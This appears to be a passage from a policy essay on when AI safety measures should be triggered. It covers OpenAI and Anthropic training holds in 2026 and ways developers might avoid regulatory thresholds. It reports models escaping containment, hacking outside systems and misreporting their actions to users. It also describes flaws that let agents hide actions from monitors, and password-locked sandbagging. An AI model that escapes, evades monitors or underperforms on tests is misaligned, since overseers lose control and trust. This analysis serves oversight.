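The retired goal also set out when Anthropic would audit models for signs of misalignment. The company planned to finish an audit before publicly releasing any model significantly more capable than those in its previous risk report. For internal models that might pose notable new risks, it promised an audit only within "a reasonable period of time" after deployment. Its Responsible Scaling Officer could, "and usually will", allow temporary internal use before the audit was complete. The company then had to finish the audit and seek a second approval, and it would examine these decisions in its risk reports.

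Anthropic warned that some of the work, particularly examining a model's inner workings, might take longer than the time before a first release, so some flexibility is understandable. The second approval is also a useful safeguard. But the company set no deadline for auditing a model already working on the company's own systems, though it set a 90-day limit for publishing a document. It is also unclear how much of the rule still applies. The July 2026 policy includes systematic assessments of this kind in a list of plans, but according to a footnote, the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere.

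OpenAI's rules for internal deployment differ between documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal duties, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own approach. The new framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", which OpenAI doesn't specify, and then only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

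The triggers in this second framework are looser in other ways. OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it updates a model or has reason to believe that the risk has changed. Every six months it decides whether to update its reports on its most capable models, but it can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A plan can therefore excuse OpenAI from a measure, much as having no plan would excuse Developer A. The framework doesn't specify what happens if the new model is late.

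However, the second framework covers smaller disasters. Its threshold is close to California's 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also designates the second framework as its framework under California law, so it is probably the easiest for the state to enforce. The clearer rules on internal use, though, are in the Preparedness Framework and the November 2026 post. Anthropic likewise handles its legal duties in separate compliance documents and describes the RSP as voluntary.

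Under most of these policies, Developer A would not know when it had to disconnect its training environments. A capability threshold would depend on tests of the model, and a review before internal deployment would come after training. OpenAI currently deals with the problem more directly by keeping whole research clusters off the internet, for testing as well as training, so nobody has to decide whether a new run has begun.

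## What happened when developers made training wait for safeguards in 2026?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed some of their training until they judged that their safeguards were ready. This is roughly the reverse of Developer A's proposal, which is to keep working and delay the safety measure. The order matters most when the safety work runs late, because Developer A's plan would then prolong the risk, while a hold would delay the training.

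The table compares four of these holds. In each case, the company chose when to stop and judges whether it has met its own condition for going ahead.

| Hold | What set it off | What stopped | What continued | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in August | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that the upcoming model Astra might have Critical hacking abilities | RL on its latest models intended for deployment | Smaller-scale training and tests, other research, products | Better-protected research environments and wider monitoring |
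| OpenAI, until 28 August | The same | Its largest planned frontier RL run | The same | Tested safeguards and more evidence that its models behave as intended |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Attacks by its own AI agents on its research environments | Stronger containment |
| Anthropic, November to January or later | No specific incident | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Work other than that pretraining | Enough progress on safety to satisfy the company |

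### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI's response began before the two-week pause. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it soon restored a narrower way to execute code, then reviewed the affected work piece by piece to decide what could resume.

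According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra on 7 August until the work met stricter security controls. Some training and testing already met those controls and continued. Much of the other work was still paused on 18 August, and OpenAI was moving safety research into the new environments first.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) shows that the pause on RL did not cover smaller runs. OpenAI kept those going to learn how its models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked before it started the largest run. But a small run can also involve a capable model with tools, so the exception left some of the risk in place, and OpenAI itself decided which runs were small enough to continue.

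### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. The August improvements did not prevent another escape, although they may have helped the company notice and contain it.

This time OpenAI stopped much more of its work, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days while teams of AI agents attacked its research environments. It says it fixed the flaws they found. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. It also said it had made such attacks part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can proceed.

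The result of an attack is better evidence than a company's general confidence, because someone else could repeat the attack. But this result depends on the monitors working. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The patches may well work, but OpenAI had been training again for three weeks by then, and no outsider had confirmed them.

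OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed. An investigator relying on public announcements would have missed the first three weeks.

The attacks also show why a hold usually needs an exception. The agents ran on OpenAI's most capable hacking models, the kind the company was trying to contain. A rule against running such models until containment was secure would have prohibited one of the best ways to test the containment. OpenAI could reasonably make this exception, but it still needed people watching the agents and a way to stop them.

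### Safety cases and stage reviews

OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases while its training was paused. In its statement of 28 September, it said that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run".

The word "continuing" makes this a much wider trigger than Developer A's "before its next frontier training run". A run already under way would also need documentation, so a developer could not avoid the requirement by describing new training as an extension of the old. However, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

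The guidelines would have a developer argue for the safety of a run in three ways. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them as follows:

- **Alignment**, or making a model behave as its developers intend. The developer should check its training data, penalise models that exploit their tests, and set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before the run has to stop.
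- **Containment.** The developer should repeatedly attack the training environment, using versions of the model saved during the run, and attack every service that the model could touch.
- **Monitoring.** The developer should watch what agents do as they do it, alert a person on call, pause an affected run automatically before it causes harm, and keep records that nobody can alter later.

OpenAI also proposed that several senior managers review the safety case and that each be able to veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The reviewers would include a head or vice-president of research, a head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company would consider this in their performance reviews.

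Individual vetoes offer some protection because a manager with doubts doesn't have to persuade the others. But all of these managers work for the company that wants the run, and they may own shares in it. Making safety part of their performance reviews offsets this only if the company marks down managers who finish a run on time with a poor safety case. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wasn't sure the guidelines as a whole would be enough, but thought they would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out.

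The September guidelines cover only RL, while the reviews OpenAI described in November govern the moves to internal and external deployment. During research, when the company is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Alignment matters more as the model gains wider access, and at each review, reviewers judge whether the protections together are sufficient for that access.

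A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" also review them, but that wording doesn't specify how often anyone beyond the responsible teams looks at a decision.

OpenAI also made it easier to stop work that had passed a review. In August, it expected staff to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. The September guidelines called for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledged such an alert in time. By November, IT之家 reported, OpenAI had a "Control Room" that could cut off further model output from research work within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. The switch is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own.

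OpenAI could still begin pretraining a new model before either check took effect, because the guidelines apply to RL and the reviews apply when a model leaves research.

### Anthropic's delay to pretraining

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had also paused training in its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks over the summer and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. Earlier that summer, it had disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

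Anthropic's next hold came much earlier in a model's development. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the delay as one of several voluntary first steps towards rules he wants legislators to adopt, including compulsory limits on the pace of development.

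According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said no specific security incident or concern prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and its models' alignment, and it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

A postponement at this stage has an advantage over OpenAI's pauses because the new model has no weights to steal and no ability to escape until pretraining begins. But the delay doesn't stop Anthropic from using its existing models or training them further, and those were the models involved in its summer incidents.

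January is the earliest that training can start, not a backstop date by which safety measures must be in place. This is safer for new hazards, because the dangerous activity can't go ahead if the safeguards are late. But a developer still needs a backstop date for hazards that already exist.

On the same day, Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to build its successors, except for safety and security work. This partly addresses a weakness in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had allowed temporary internal use of a model before Anthropic finished auditing it. If a model were ready on 1 March, staff could immediately use it to look for security flaws, but they could not use it to write training code for the next model until 15 March. Auditors would have those two weeks to find problems before the model could influence its successor.

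But if an audit takes three weeks, a 14-day wait ends before the results arrive. Anthropic would have to extend the wait until the audit was complete to make it a hold point, a stage where work must stop until it passes a stated check. The exemption also needs a clear boundary. For example, improving a tool that monitors training is security work, but the tool might also make training more efficient.

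### Is OpenAI's condition circular?

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the halt for a Critical model lasts until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". Critics can fairly call this circular, because OpenAI also writes the standard, and it hadn't published one when it said Astra might be Critical. A developer that promised to hold a training run until its safeguards were adequate could later define "adequate" as whatever it had installed, and so keep the promise with almost any safeguards.

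Read literally, the condition is even weaker, because a company can specify a safeguard without installing it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary OpenAI published with the framework, closes part of this gap. It says Critical systems need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks during development. That implies working safeguards, but OpenAI still decides what is sufficient.

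OpenAI had already ended one hold in a similar way before the Hugging Face incident. It had paused internal use of a long-running model that had got out of its restricted environment, then replayed a small set of earlier sessions with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the model's misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low-severity, so it restored limited access. It had not published in advance how many misses it would accept, or how serious they could be. OpenAI later deliberately left its deployment safeguards off when it tested its models' hacking abilities, in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

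OpenAI's statement of 18 August supplied much of what the framework lacked. For work involving Astra, and for any other hacking-related work, the company required its strictest security. Its conditions included:

- Stronger isolation for any work that executes code written by a model.
- Network controls designed so that a single compromised task or service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.
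- Monitoring of all RL training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and of every use of Astra with tools.
- An alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system picking up worrying activity.

Some of these conditions are specific enough for an outsider to test. An evaluator with access could deliberately compromise one service to see whether it opened a path to the internet, or list every task that uses tools and check that the monitors cover each one. OpenAI also kept work paused until it had moved to the new environments, which is more than the framework's wording requires, so the condition had become meaningful by the time the largest run restarted.

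The criticism still holds on two points. OpenAI wrote these requirements after the trigger had been met, when it already knew which run it wanted to start and how much it would lose with each week of delay. It also decided itself whether it had met them. For the largest run it wanted "more evidence of alignment", but didn't say how much would be enough. The September escape came little more than three weeks after OpenAI had judged its safeguards good enough for that run.

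OpenAI would have found it difficult to write a detailed standard in April 2025 for a kind of model that nobody had built. But it could have published a rough one and revised it as its models improved, as Karnofsky recommends.

Anthropic's condition for January is vaguer than OpenAI's conditions in August, because Anthropic only has to be satisfied with its own progress. Amodei also writes in his essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. In response, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic would realise this in time, or would then stop. Amodei himself says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

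### What the holds cost

The 2026 holds are good evidence that a frontier developer can stop work already under way. OpenAI halted work on its most capable models within days of an incident, repaired its systems and resumed less than two weeks later. Disconnecting Developer A's idle or nearly idle training environments is a much smaller job.

However, InfoCom reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote on 30 November that the pause had put the company at a competitive disadvantage. They said OpenAI had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. They want companies to agree on common standards so that the more careful ones don't fall behind.

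Amodei calls Anthropic's six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up almost half of its lead. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR had estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

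Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A single day's price can reflect many other things, so the rise doesn't show that the delay was free, let alone profitable. But it weakens the argument that shareholders will always punish a company for slowing down.

### Would companies wait without public pressure?

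Most of these holds followed incidents that were already public or that the company expected to disclose, while journalists and officials were watching closely. Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that a company will wait without a new incident, but it came after months of pressure on the industry and while Anthropic was campaigning for new laws. Amodei had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that companies must improve their models more slowly, so he would have found it awkward to begin the next large run on schedule.

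Anthropic was also well placed to wait. In late September, thezvi argued that Anthropic's latest model gave it a clear lead at the top of the market, so it could hold back its next ones. A company that had fallen behind would find a similar delay much harder to accept.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of restraint than it first appears. The model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Altman described the decision as normal business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. Even without a safety policy, a company would have reason to hold back a product its customers would dislike. OpenAI also hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, so cancelling the release could lead to further training.

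The public record is probably also incomplete. Companies have good reason to announce a pause but little reason to disclose that their managers considered one and decided against it. Without data on those decisions, nobody can say how often safety concerns lead to a pause.

None of the holds had lasted long by December 2026. OpenAI's 11 days and Anthropic's planned six weeks are short enough for a leading company to keep most of its lead. Developer A's 26-week security upgrade would be harder to wait for, particularly if a rival released a better model in the tenth week.

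## How can a developer avoid or postpone a trigger?

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to delay some of their training in 2026. A developer that doesn't want to wait may be able to arrange its work so that the trigger occurs much later or never. There is little research on this behavior in AI, but economists have measured it for American coal power plants, which faced strict pollution limits only if they were new or substantially modified.

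### Old power plants and "routine maintenance"

The Clean Air Act of 1970 set limits for new plants but exempted existing ones, which is called grandfathering. Hsu (2006), in *What's Old Is New*, recounts the arguments that governments shouldn't change the rules after a plant is built and that pollution controls are cheaper to install during construction. Lawmakers expected the old plants to close after about 30 years, but more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018, according to Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *Still your grandfather's boiler*.

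In 1977, Congress tightened the limits and created New Source Review, a permit process for new plants and for "major modifications" of existing ones. In practice, a new coal plant now needed a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. The EPA put the cost of a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler at $25 million to $150 million. An owner could avoid that expense by repairing an old plant instead of replacing it, as long as the repairs counted as routine maintenance.

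Nobody could say exactly where routine maintenance ended. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, describe four attempts to settle it:

- In 1988, the EPA decided that Wisconsin Electric's plan to overhaul several coal units was not routine, because it would extend their lives. A court agreed in 1990.
- In 1999, the Justice Department sued seven utility companies and the Tennessee Valley Authority, in some cases over work done 15 to 20 years earlier. The companies said the government had radically redefined routine maintenance, which the EPA denied.
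- In 2000, Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a design that used less fuel. An EPA official ruled that this would be a major modification, and the company agreed to hold the plant's output at its previous level.
- In 2003, the EPA issued a rule that treated work as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the plant's capital costs in a year.

Under the 2003 rule, the owner of a $500 million plant could have spent $100 million every year, or the plant's full value in five years, without the work counting as a major modification. A federal appeals court blocked the rule before it took effect and struck it down in 2006.

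Whether a change counted as a modification also depended on how emissions were measured. Duke Energy had refurbished old units so that they could run for more hours, and argued that this was not a modification because the units emitted no more per hour. In 2007, the Supreme Court held that the EPA could look at a plant's yearly emissions instead.

### What the exemption did to the plants

In *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, Stavins (2005) models a company that runs a machine until its rising maintenance cost equals what it earns. Suppose a power plant earns $100 million a year before maintenance, and maintenance costs $5 million in the first year and $5 million more each year after that. The owner closes the plant after 20 years. If a rule makes new plants more expensive, fewer companies build them and the price of electricity rises. If the old plant then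 earns $120 million a year, its owner keeps it running for 24 years.

If old plants are also dirtier, a stricter limit on new ones can increase total pollution for a time. Stavins concludes from earlier studies that such rules delay replacement, and that they slow environmental progress in some cases but not all.

Bushnell and Wolfram studied the narrower question of whether owners held back investment for fear of triggering New Source Review. They compared plants without scrubbers, which had a lot to lose, with plants that already had them. Their data covered 329 coal plants from 1988 to 2004, and they treated 1998 to 2002 as the years of strict enforcement.

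Their simpler comparisons found no statistically clear effect. After they excluded plants that had joined an emissions trading scheme early, and allowed for breakdowns affecting output and spending at the same time, they found that capital spending at the plants at risk fell by 6.1% relative to the others. There were signs that spending caught up later. Fuel efficiency didn't suffer, and the data ruled out even a 1% deterioration. The published version, *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012), also reports lower investment but no discernible effect on other inputs or on emissions.

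These results are fairly good evidence that companies will put off work to avoid a trigger, but weak evidence that the delay did any harm, at least over a few years. They also suggest that the industry exaggerated when it called New Source Review the greatest barrier to more efficient plants.

The exemption itself seems to have done more damage. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory et al., 2025) used a new dataset of state pollution rules to compare exempt boilers with regulated ones. Exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a fall from about 4% to 1.6%. If those rates stayed constant for 20 years, 72% of exempt boilers would survive, compared with 44% of regulated ones. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or 48 days.

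The study estimates that the extra sulphur dioxide causes up to $2.5 billion in damage a year. The team's 2022 working paper gave a figure of up to $65 billion, so I wouldn't rely much on either number. Both versions report that exempt boilers ran more and retired later.

Threatening to enforce a trigger can also help. *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, 2007) found that the plants the EPA was most likely to sue cut their emissions shortly before the 1999 lawsuits.

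Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, accept that the Bush administration's looser policy on what counts as a "modification" encouraged some useful upgrades to old plants, but argue that it discouraged others that would otherwise have happened. An owner who can refurbish an old plant indefinitely has less reason to build a clean one. They conclude that grandfathering without significant limits creates bad incentives and isn't justified by fairness.

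Stavins expects the worst results where equipment wears out and becomes obsolete slowly, as power plants do. A frontier model can be obsolete within a year or two, so its developer has little reason to keep it unchanged for decades to preserve an exemption. But the developer can keep improving the model, much as a utility could keep replacing parts of an old plant.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers face a similar choice between changing an old design and starting a new one. The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. In 2017, it certified the 737 MAX, which had larger engines in a different position, as a change to the existing design.

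A significantly changed aircraft generally has to meet current standards, but the FAA allows exceptions. Older standards can still apply to parts the change doesn't affect, or when meeting the new ones would be impractical or add little safety. The 737 MAX got one exception for its crew alerts. Modern standards require a system that ranks warnings by urgency to help pilots decide what to deal with first. Boeing argued that refitting the 737's cockpit to meet them in full would be impractical, and the FAA agreed.

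Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty sensor data led new flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots faced several alerts at once. A modern alerting system might have helped them, although it would not have fixed the software.

In December 2020, Congress prohibited the FAA from certifying any more airliners without modern crew alerts after 27 December 2022. Two more versions of Boeing's 737 MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, weren't ready by then, and Boeing lobbied for relief. Congress exempted applications filed before the 2020 law, and the president signed the exemption two days after the deadline.

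In return, Congress required other improvements across the MAX fleet, including an extra source of data on the angle between the wings and the airflow. Airlines must refit existing aircraft within three years of the MAX 10's certification. Congress had replaced a calendar date with a trigger that depends partly on Boeing's progress, so the refit falls due later if the MAX 10's certification is delayed.

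A reasonable argument for the exemption was that pilots often switch between versions of the 737, and different alerts in otherwise similar cockpits could confuse them. But that argument becomes stronger with every aircraft built to the old design, so a company can strengthen its case for never making a change by deferring it for long enough.

### Ways around AI law

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, set out how companies might do similar things under the EU's AI Act. They use the word "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. To be on their list, a strategy must be legal, contrary to the law's intent, and worth the company's while. They sort the strategies by what the company is trying to escape:

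- **The law's scope.** A company could argue that its product isn't an AI system, or has no connection with the EU market. For example, it might have staff outside the EU read a model's output and then make the decisions that affect EU customers. The Act's preamble tries to prevent this by covering output intended for use in the EU.
- **Exemptions.** A company could describe commercial work as scientific research, or release a model as open source while withholding what others need to use it.
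- **Stricter categories.** A company could keep a model below the threshold for systemic risk, or arrange for another company to be legally responsible for it.

These are mostly hypotheses, supported by examples from other fields. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the rules didn't cover. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 or raise development costs by as much as 17%. A cost of €400,000 would hardly matter to a frontier developer, which has more to fear from delays and restrictions.

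A developer can avoid capability triggers in a different way, by influencing the tests. It could choose benchmarks on which its model looks weak. It could also train the model to underperform unless the prompt contains a password, which researchers have done with models whose weights anyone can download. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to reduce emissions only during official tests.

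### Splitting a run

Developer A might also divide its training into stages that each fall below the threshold. Suppose it pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and later uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP for RL. Neither stage reaches 10^26 FLOP, but together they use 1.1 × 10^26.

| Rule | Does it add the stages? | When the model crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | Yes | A sixth of the way through pretraining |
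| California's SB 53, more than 10^26 operations | Yes | Four-fifths of the way through RL |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, if read like California's law, which it closely follows | The same as in California |
| A promise about any single run above 10^26 FLOP | No | Never |

A developer gains nothing by splitting a training run under EU or California law, provided one company does all the training and counts the computation honestly. The EU counts "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training", and California's total also includes later training.

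The developer might still gain some time. If the RL takes ten weeks at a steady pace, the model doesn't become a frontier model in California until the end of the eighth week. A newcomer that planned both stages from the start would be a frontier developer as soon as pretraining began, because the law also covers a company that has started to train such a model. But if it decided on the RL only after pretraining, it could plausibly say that its duties began later. An investigator would need to see the original training plan to know when the company made that decision.

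The promise in the last row is one reading of Developer A's letter, which doesn't define "frontier training run". Under that reading, the company could build a model above California's threshold without ever having to disconnect its training environments.

Adding the stages together doesn't deal with distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, then 5 × 10^24 to produce its answers and train a small model on them. Yew and colleagues note that distilled models can perform nearly as well as larger ones on some benchmarks, yet this small model would be at half the EU's threshold. The European Commission can still designate it as posing systemic risk. California's definition depends on computation alone, so the small model would fall outside it. The developer would still be covered because of the large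 model.

When training is spread over many devices, nobody may know exactly how much computation the model took. Yew and colleagues say this could give a developer a reasonable excuse for not noticing that the model had crossed the threshold.

### Training an old model further

A developer could keep training an existing base model, which is the closest equivalent to refurbishing a power plant. The EU gives developers a limited incentive to do this, because models released before August 2025 get extra time to comply and later updates don't end it. The EU's exemption for old high-risk systems is more generous, but a significant design change ends it.

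California's running total blocks the same strategy for models that approach 10^26. Suppose an old model took 8 × 10^25 to train, and its developer adds 5 × 10^24 every three months. Although each update is small, the fourth brings the total to exactly 10^26, and the fifth takes it over.

The updated model may also need a new transparency report in California, but this is less certain because large developers write their own definition of "substantially modified". A company that compared each update only with the previous version might never find a substantial difference, even if the model had changed a great deal over two years. A utility that replaced a fifth of its plant each year could have made the same argument.

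### Leaving the weights alone

A developer can make a model considerably more capable without any training. Suppose a model finds a way into a computer system in 5% of attempts. If it makes 50 independent attempts and a program checks which ones work, its chance of at least one success is about 92%. The developer has used more computation to run the model, but no more to train it. Giving the model a web browser or a better search tool could have a similar effect.

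Laws that count training operations don't cover this, and neither would Developer A's promise. The EU's Code of Practice does, since new tools can be a reason to reassess a model's risks. The Commission could also respond by using its power to designate models.

Prompting raises the same issue for companies that adapt other people's models. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company using a high-risk system might steer it with written instructions instead of fine-tuning it, and might then argue that it had made no substantial modification. Unlike fine-tuning, instructions leave the weights unchanged, even if they produce much the same behaviour.

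This argument works better under some of the EU's rules than others. The one-third test for general-purpose models compares amounts of training computation, so a company that only writes prompts can't reach it. But the definition of substantial modification for high-risk systems depends on whether a change affects compliance or the system's intended purpose, and doesn't mention weights. A company that used a prompt to turn a general chatbot into a tool for rejecting job applicants would have changed its intended purpose, and could become responsible for it as the provider of a high-risk system.

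### Keeping a model inside the company

Several duties begin when a company sells or releases a model, so a developer can postpone them by using the model only internally. The AI Act also exempts models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

The word "sole" is the main obstacle, because a model that both tests research ideas and maintains a commercial product has more than one purpose. Yew and colleagues point out that the same team sometimes does both kinds of work, and that research data can end up in products. A company could classify a project as research while knowing that the results might well be used in something it sells.

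The European Commission considers some internal uses to be placing a model on the market, and California requires regular summaries of internal risk. Both make it harder to avoid or postpone a trigger this way, but neither rules it out. The Commission's test depends on what the model does for customers, so a model that only helps to build its successors might not meet it, even though that is one of the riskier uses.

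### Moving the work to an affiliate

Developer A could pretrain the model itself and have a sister company carry out the RL. California's law partly addresses this, because it counts the revenue of all affiliates together in determining whether a developer is large enough for the stricter duties. But it defines a frontier developer by the computation that the company itself has used or intends to use. In the example, one company has used 6 × 10^25 operations and the other 5 × 10^25. On a narrow reading, they would have produced a frontier model without either being a frontier developer. A court might well reject that reading, particularly if the same managers directed both companies.

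This arrangement would make it harder to avoid the EU's rules. Pretraining alone puts Developer A above 10^25 FLOP. The sister company's RL uses 83% as much computation as the original training, and a separate company normally becomes responsible for the resulting model at one-third. If the two companies argued that the sister was only acting on Developer A's behalf, they would concede that the RL was Developer A's own.

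Moving the computers abroad may achieve little either. In one case, Google argued that Illinois's biometric privacy law didn't apply because the relevant activity took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from within the state. Similarly, whether the AI Act applies depends mainly on where a company offers a model or where people use its output. If a company offers nothing in the EU, though, the locations of its work and its customers both support the argument that the Act doesn't apply.

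### Avoidance or ordinary engineering

Most of these choices also have innocent explanations. Developers add RL to existing models because starting again is expensive. They distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, and they write prompts because fine-tuning takes more effort. An investigator would have to show that the company would have chosen differently without the rule before calling a choice avoidance.

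*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives an example in which it is hard to tell whether a changed system counts as a new one, even though nobody is trying to avoid a trigger. A hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients to see first. When an outbreak changes the mix of patients, the supplier retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds limits to reduce age bias, and changes how the system explains its decisions. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. The supplier says it is still the same system, but many of the doctors think it needs a full reassessment.

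Ferrario proposes comparing a system's function and its standards of performance before and after the changes. By that test, the hospital's system would probably count as new unless the supplier had planned for the changes in advance. But many smaller updates legitimately fall short of the EU's trigger. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists retraining, recalibration and changes to supporting software among the updates that can alter a system's behaviour without requiring a new assessment.

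Plenty of direct evidence shows that ordinary work can proceed without setting off a trigger. The Hugging Face break-in happened during tests, so a measure tied to a new training run would not have applied. When OpenAI paused RL on its latest models in August 2026, it continued smaller runs for a sensible research reason. It also planned to do more RL on the base model behind the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, without a new pretraining run.

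There is much less evidence of deliberate avoidance. Yew and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was little documentation of it so far. They thought it might already be happening in education, where companies offer general-purpose models for uses that could otherwise make a system high-risk. But a company might sell a general-purpose model to schools simply because it is useful there. No AI developer is publicly known to have split a run, moved work to an affiliate or kept a model internal in order to escape a safety duty.

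Some developers have openly changed their own triggers. Anthropic reworded its promise to publish changes to Claude's constitution so that the 90-day period starts later, and OpenAI dropped its rule about testing at each doubling of effective compute. Both companies gave reasons, and neither broke a law, but outsiders can't tell how much they acted for those reasons and how much because the old triggers were inconvenient.

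The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, and California's law is less than a year old. Economists detected the change in power plants' spending because hundreds of plants reported their costs for years, and some already had scrubbers, so they had little to lose. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they don't have to notify the Commission about a model that stays just below the threshold.

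## Which event should a regulator choose as the trigger?

Developers can avoid or postpone almost any trigger to some extent, so a regulator has to choose the one with the fewest serious faults. The regulator should ask whether the event comes before the risk, whether an outsider can observe it, whether the developer can manipulate it, and whether it distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones.

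The table rates eight candidates. The ratings are rough, and some would improve if regulators had better access to developers' records.

| Trigger | Does it come before the risk? | Can an outsider observe it? | Can the developer manipulate it? | Does it track danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a run | Yes for the new model, no for existing ones | Hardly | Easily, by relabelling the run | Weakly |
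| Total training compute | Usually, because the developer can estimate it | Yes, with access to records | With difficulty | Roughly, and less well over time |
| Measured capability | Only if tests pick up warning signs | Only with access to the model | Yes, by testing weakly | Best of the eight, if the tests work |
| Internal deployment | Before internal use, but after training | Hardly | Yes, by calling the use a test | Fairly well |
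| External deployment | Before misuse by the public, but after most other risks | Easily | It can delay a release but hardly hide one | Partly |
| Change to a deployed system | Yes, if the duty comes before the change | Rarely | Yes, by making the change quietly or in small steps | Depends on the change |
| Company size or spending | Yes | Yes, from accounts | With difficulty | Weakly |
| Calendar date | Yes, if the date is early enough | Easily | No, though it can lobby for a later date | Not at all |

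### Stages of development

A trigger at the start of a training run comes early enough to protect a new model's weights from the first day, but too late to address anything existing models are already doing. Outsiders can hardly see when a run starts. When Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one. Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share listing. The legal risk of making a false statement there makes the delay more credible, but investors still can't check the dates. The developer can also relabel the run, and the start of a run is a poor indicator of danger unless the rule sets a minimum size.

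Internal deployment tracks danger better than the start of training does, because by then the model has most of its abilities and is doing real work. But this trigger comes too late to prevent the model from escaping during training or its weights from being stolen before deployment. Only the company's staff can see when internal deployment begins, and the company could avoid the trigger by describing months of useful work as a test.

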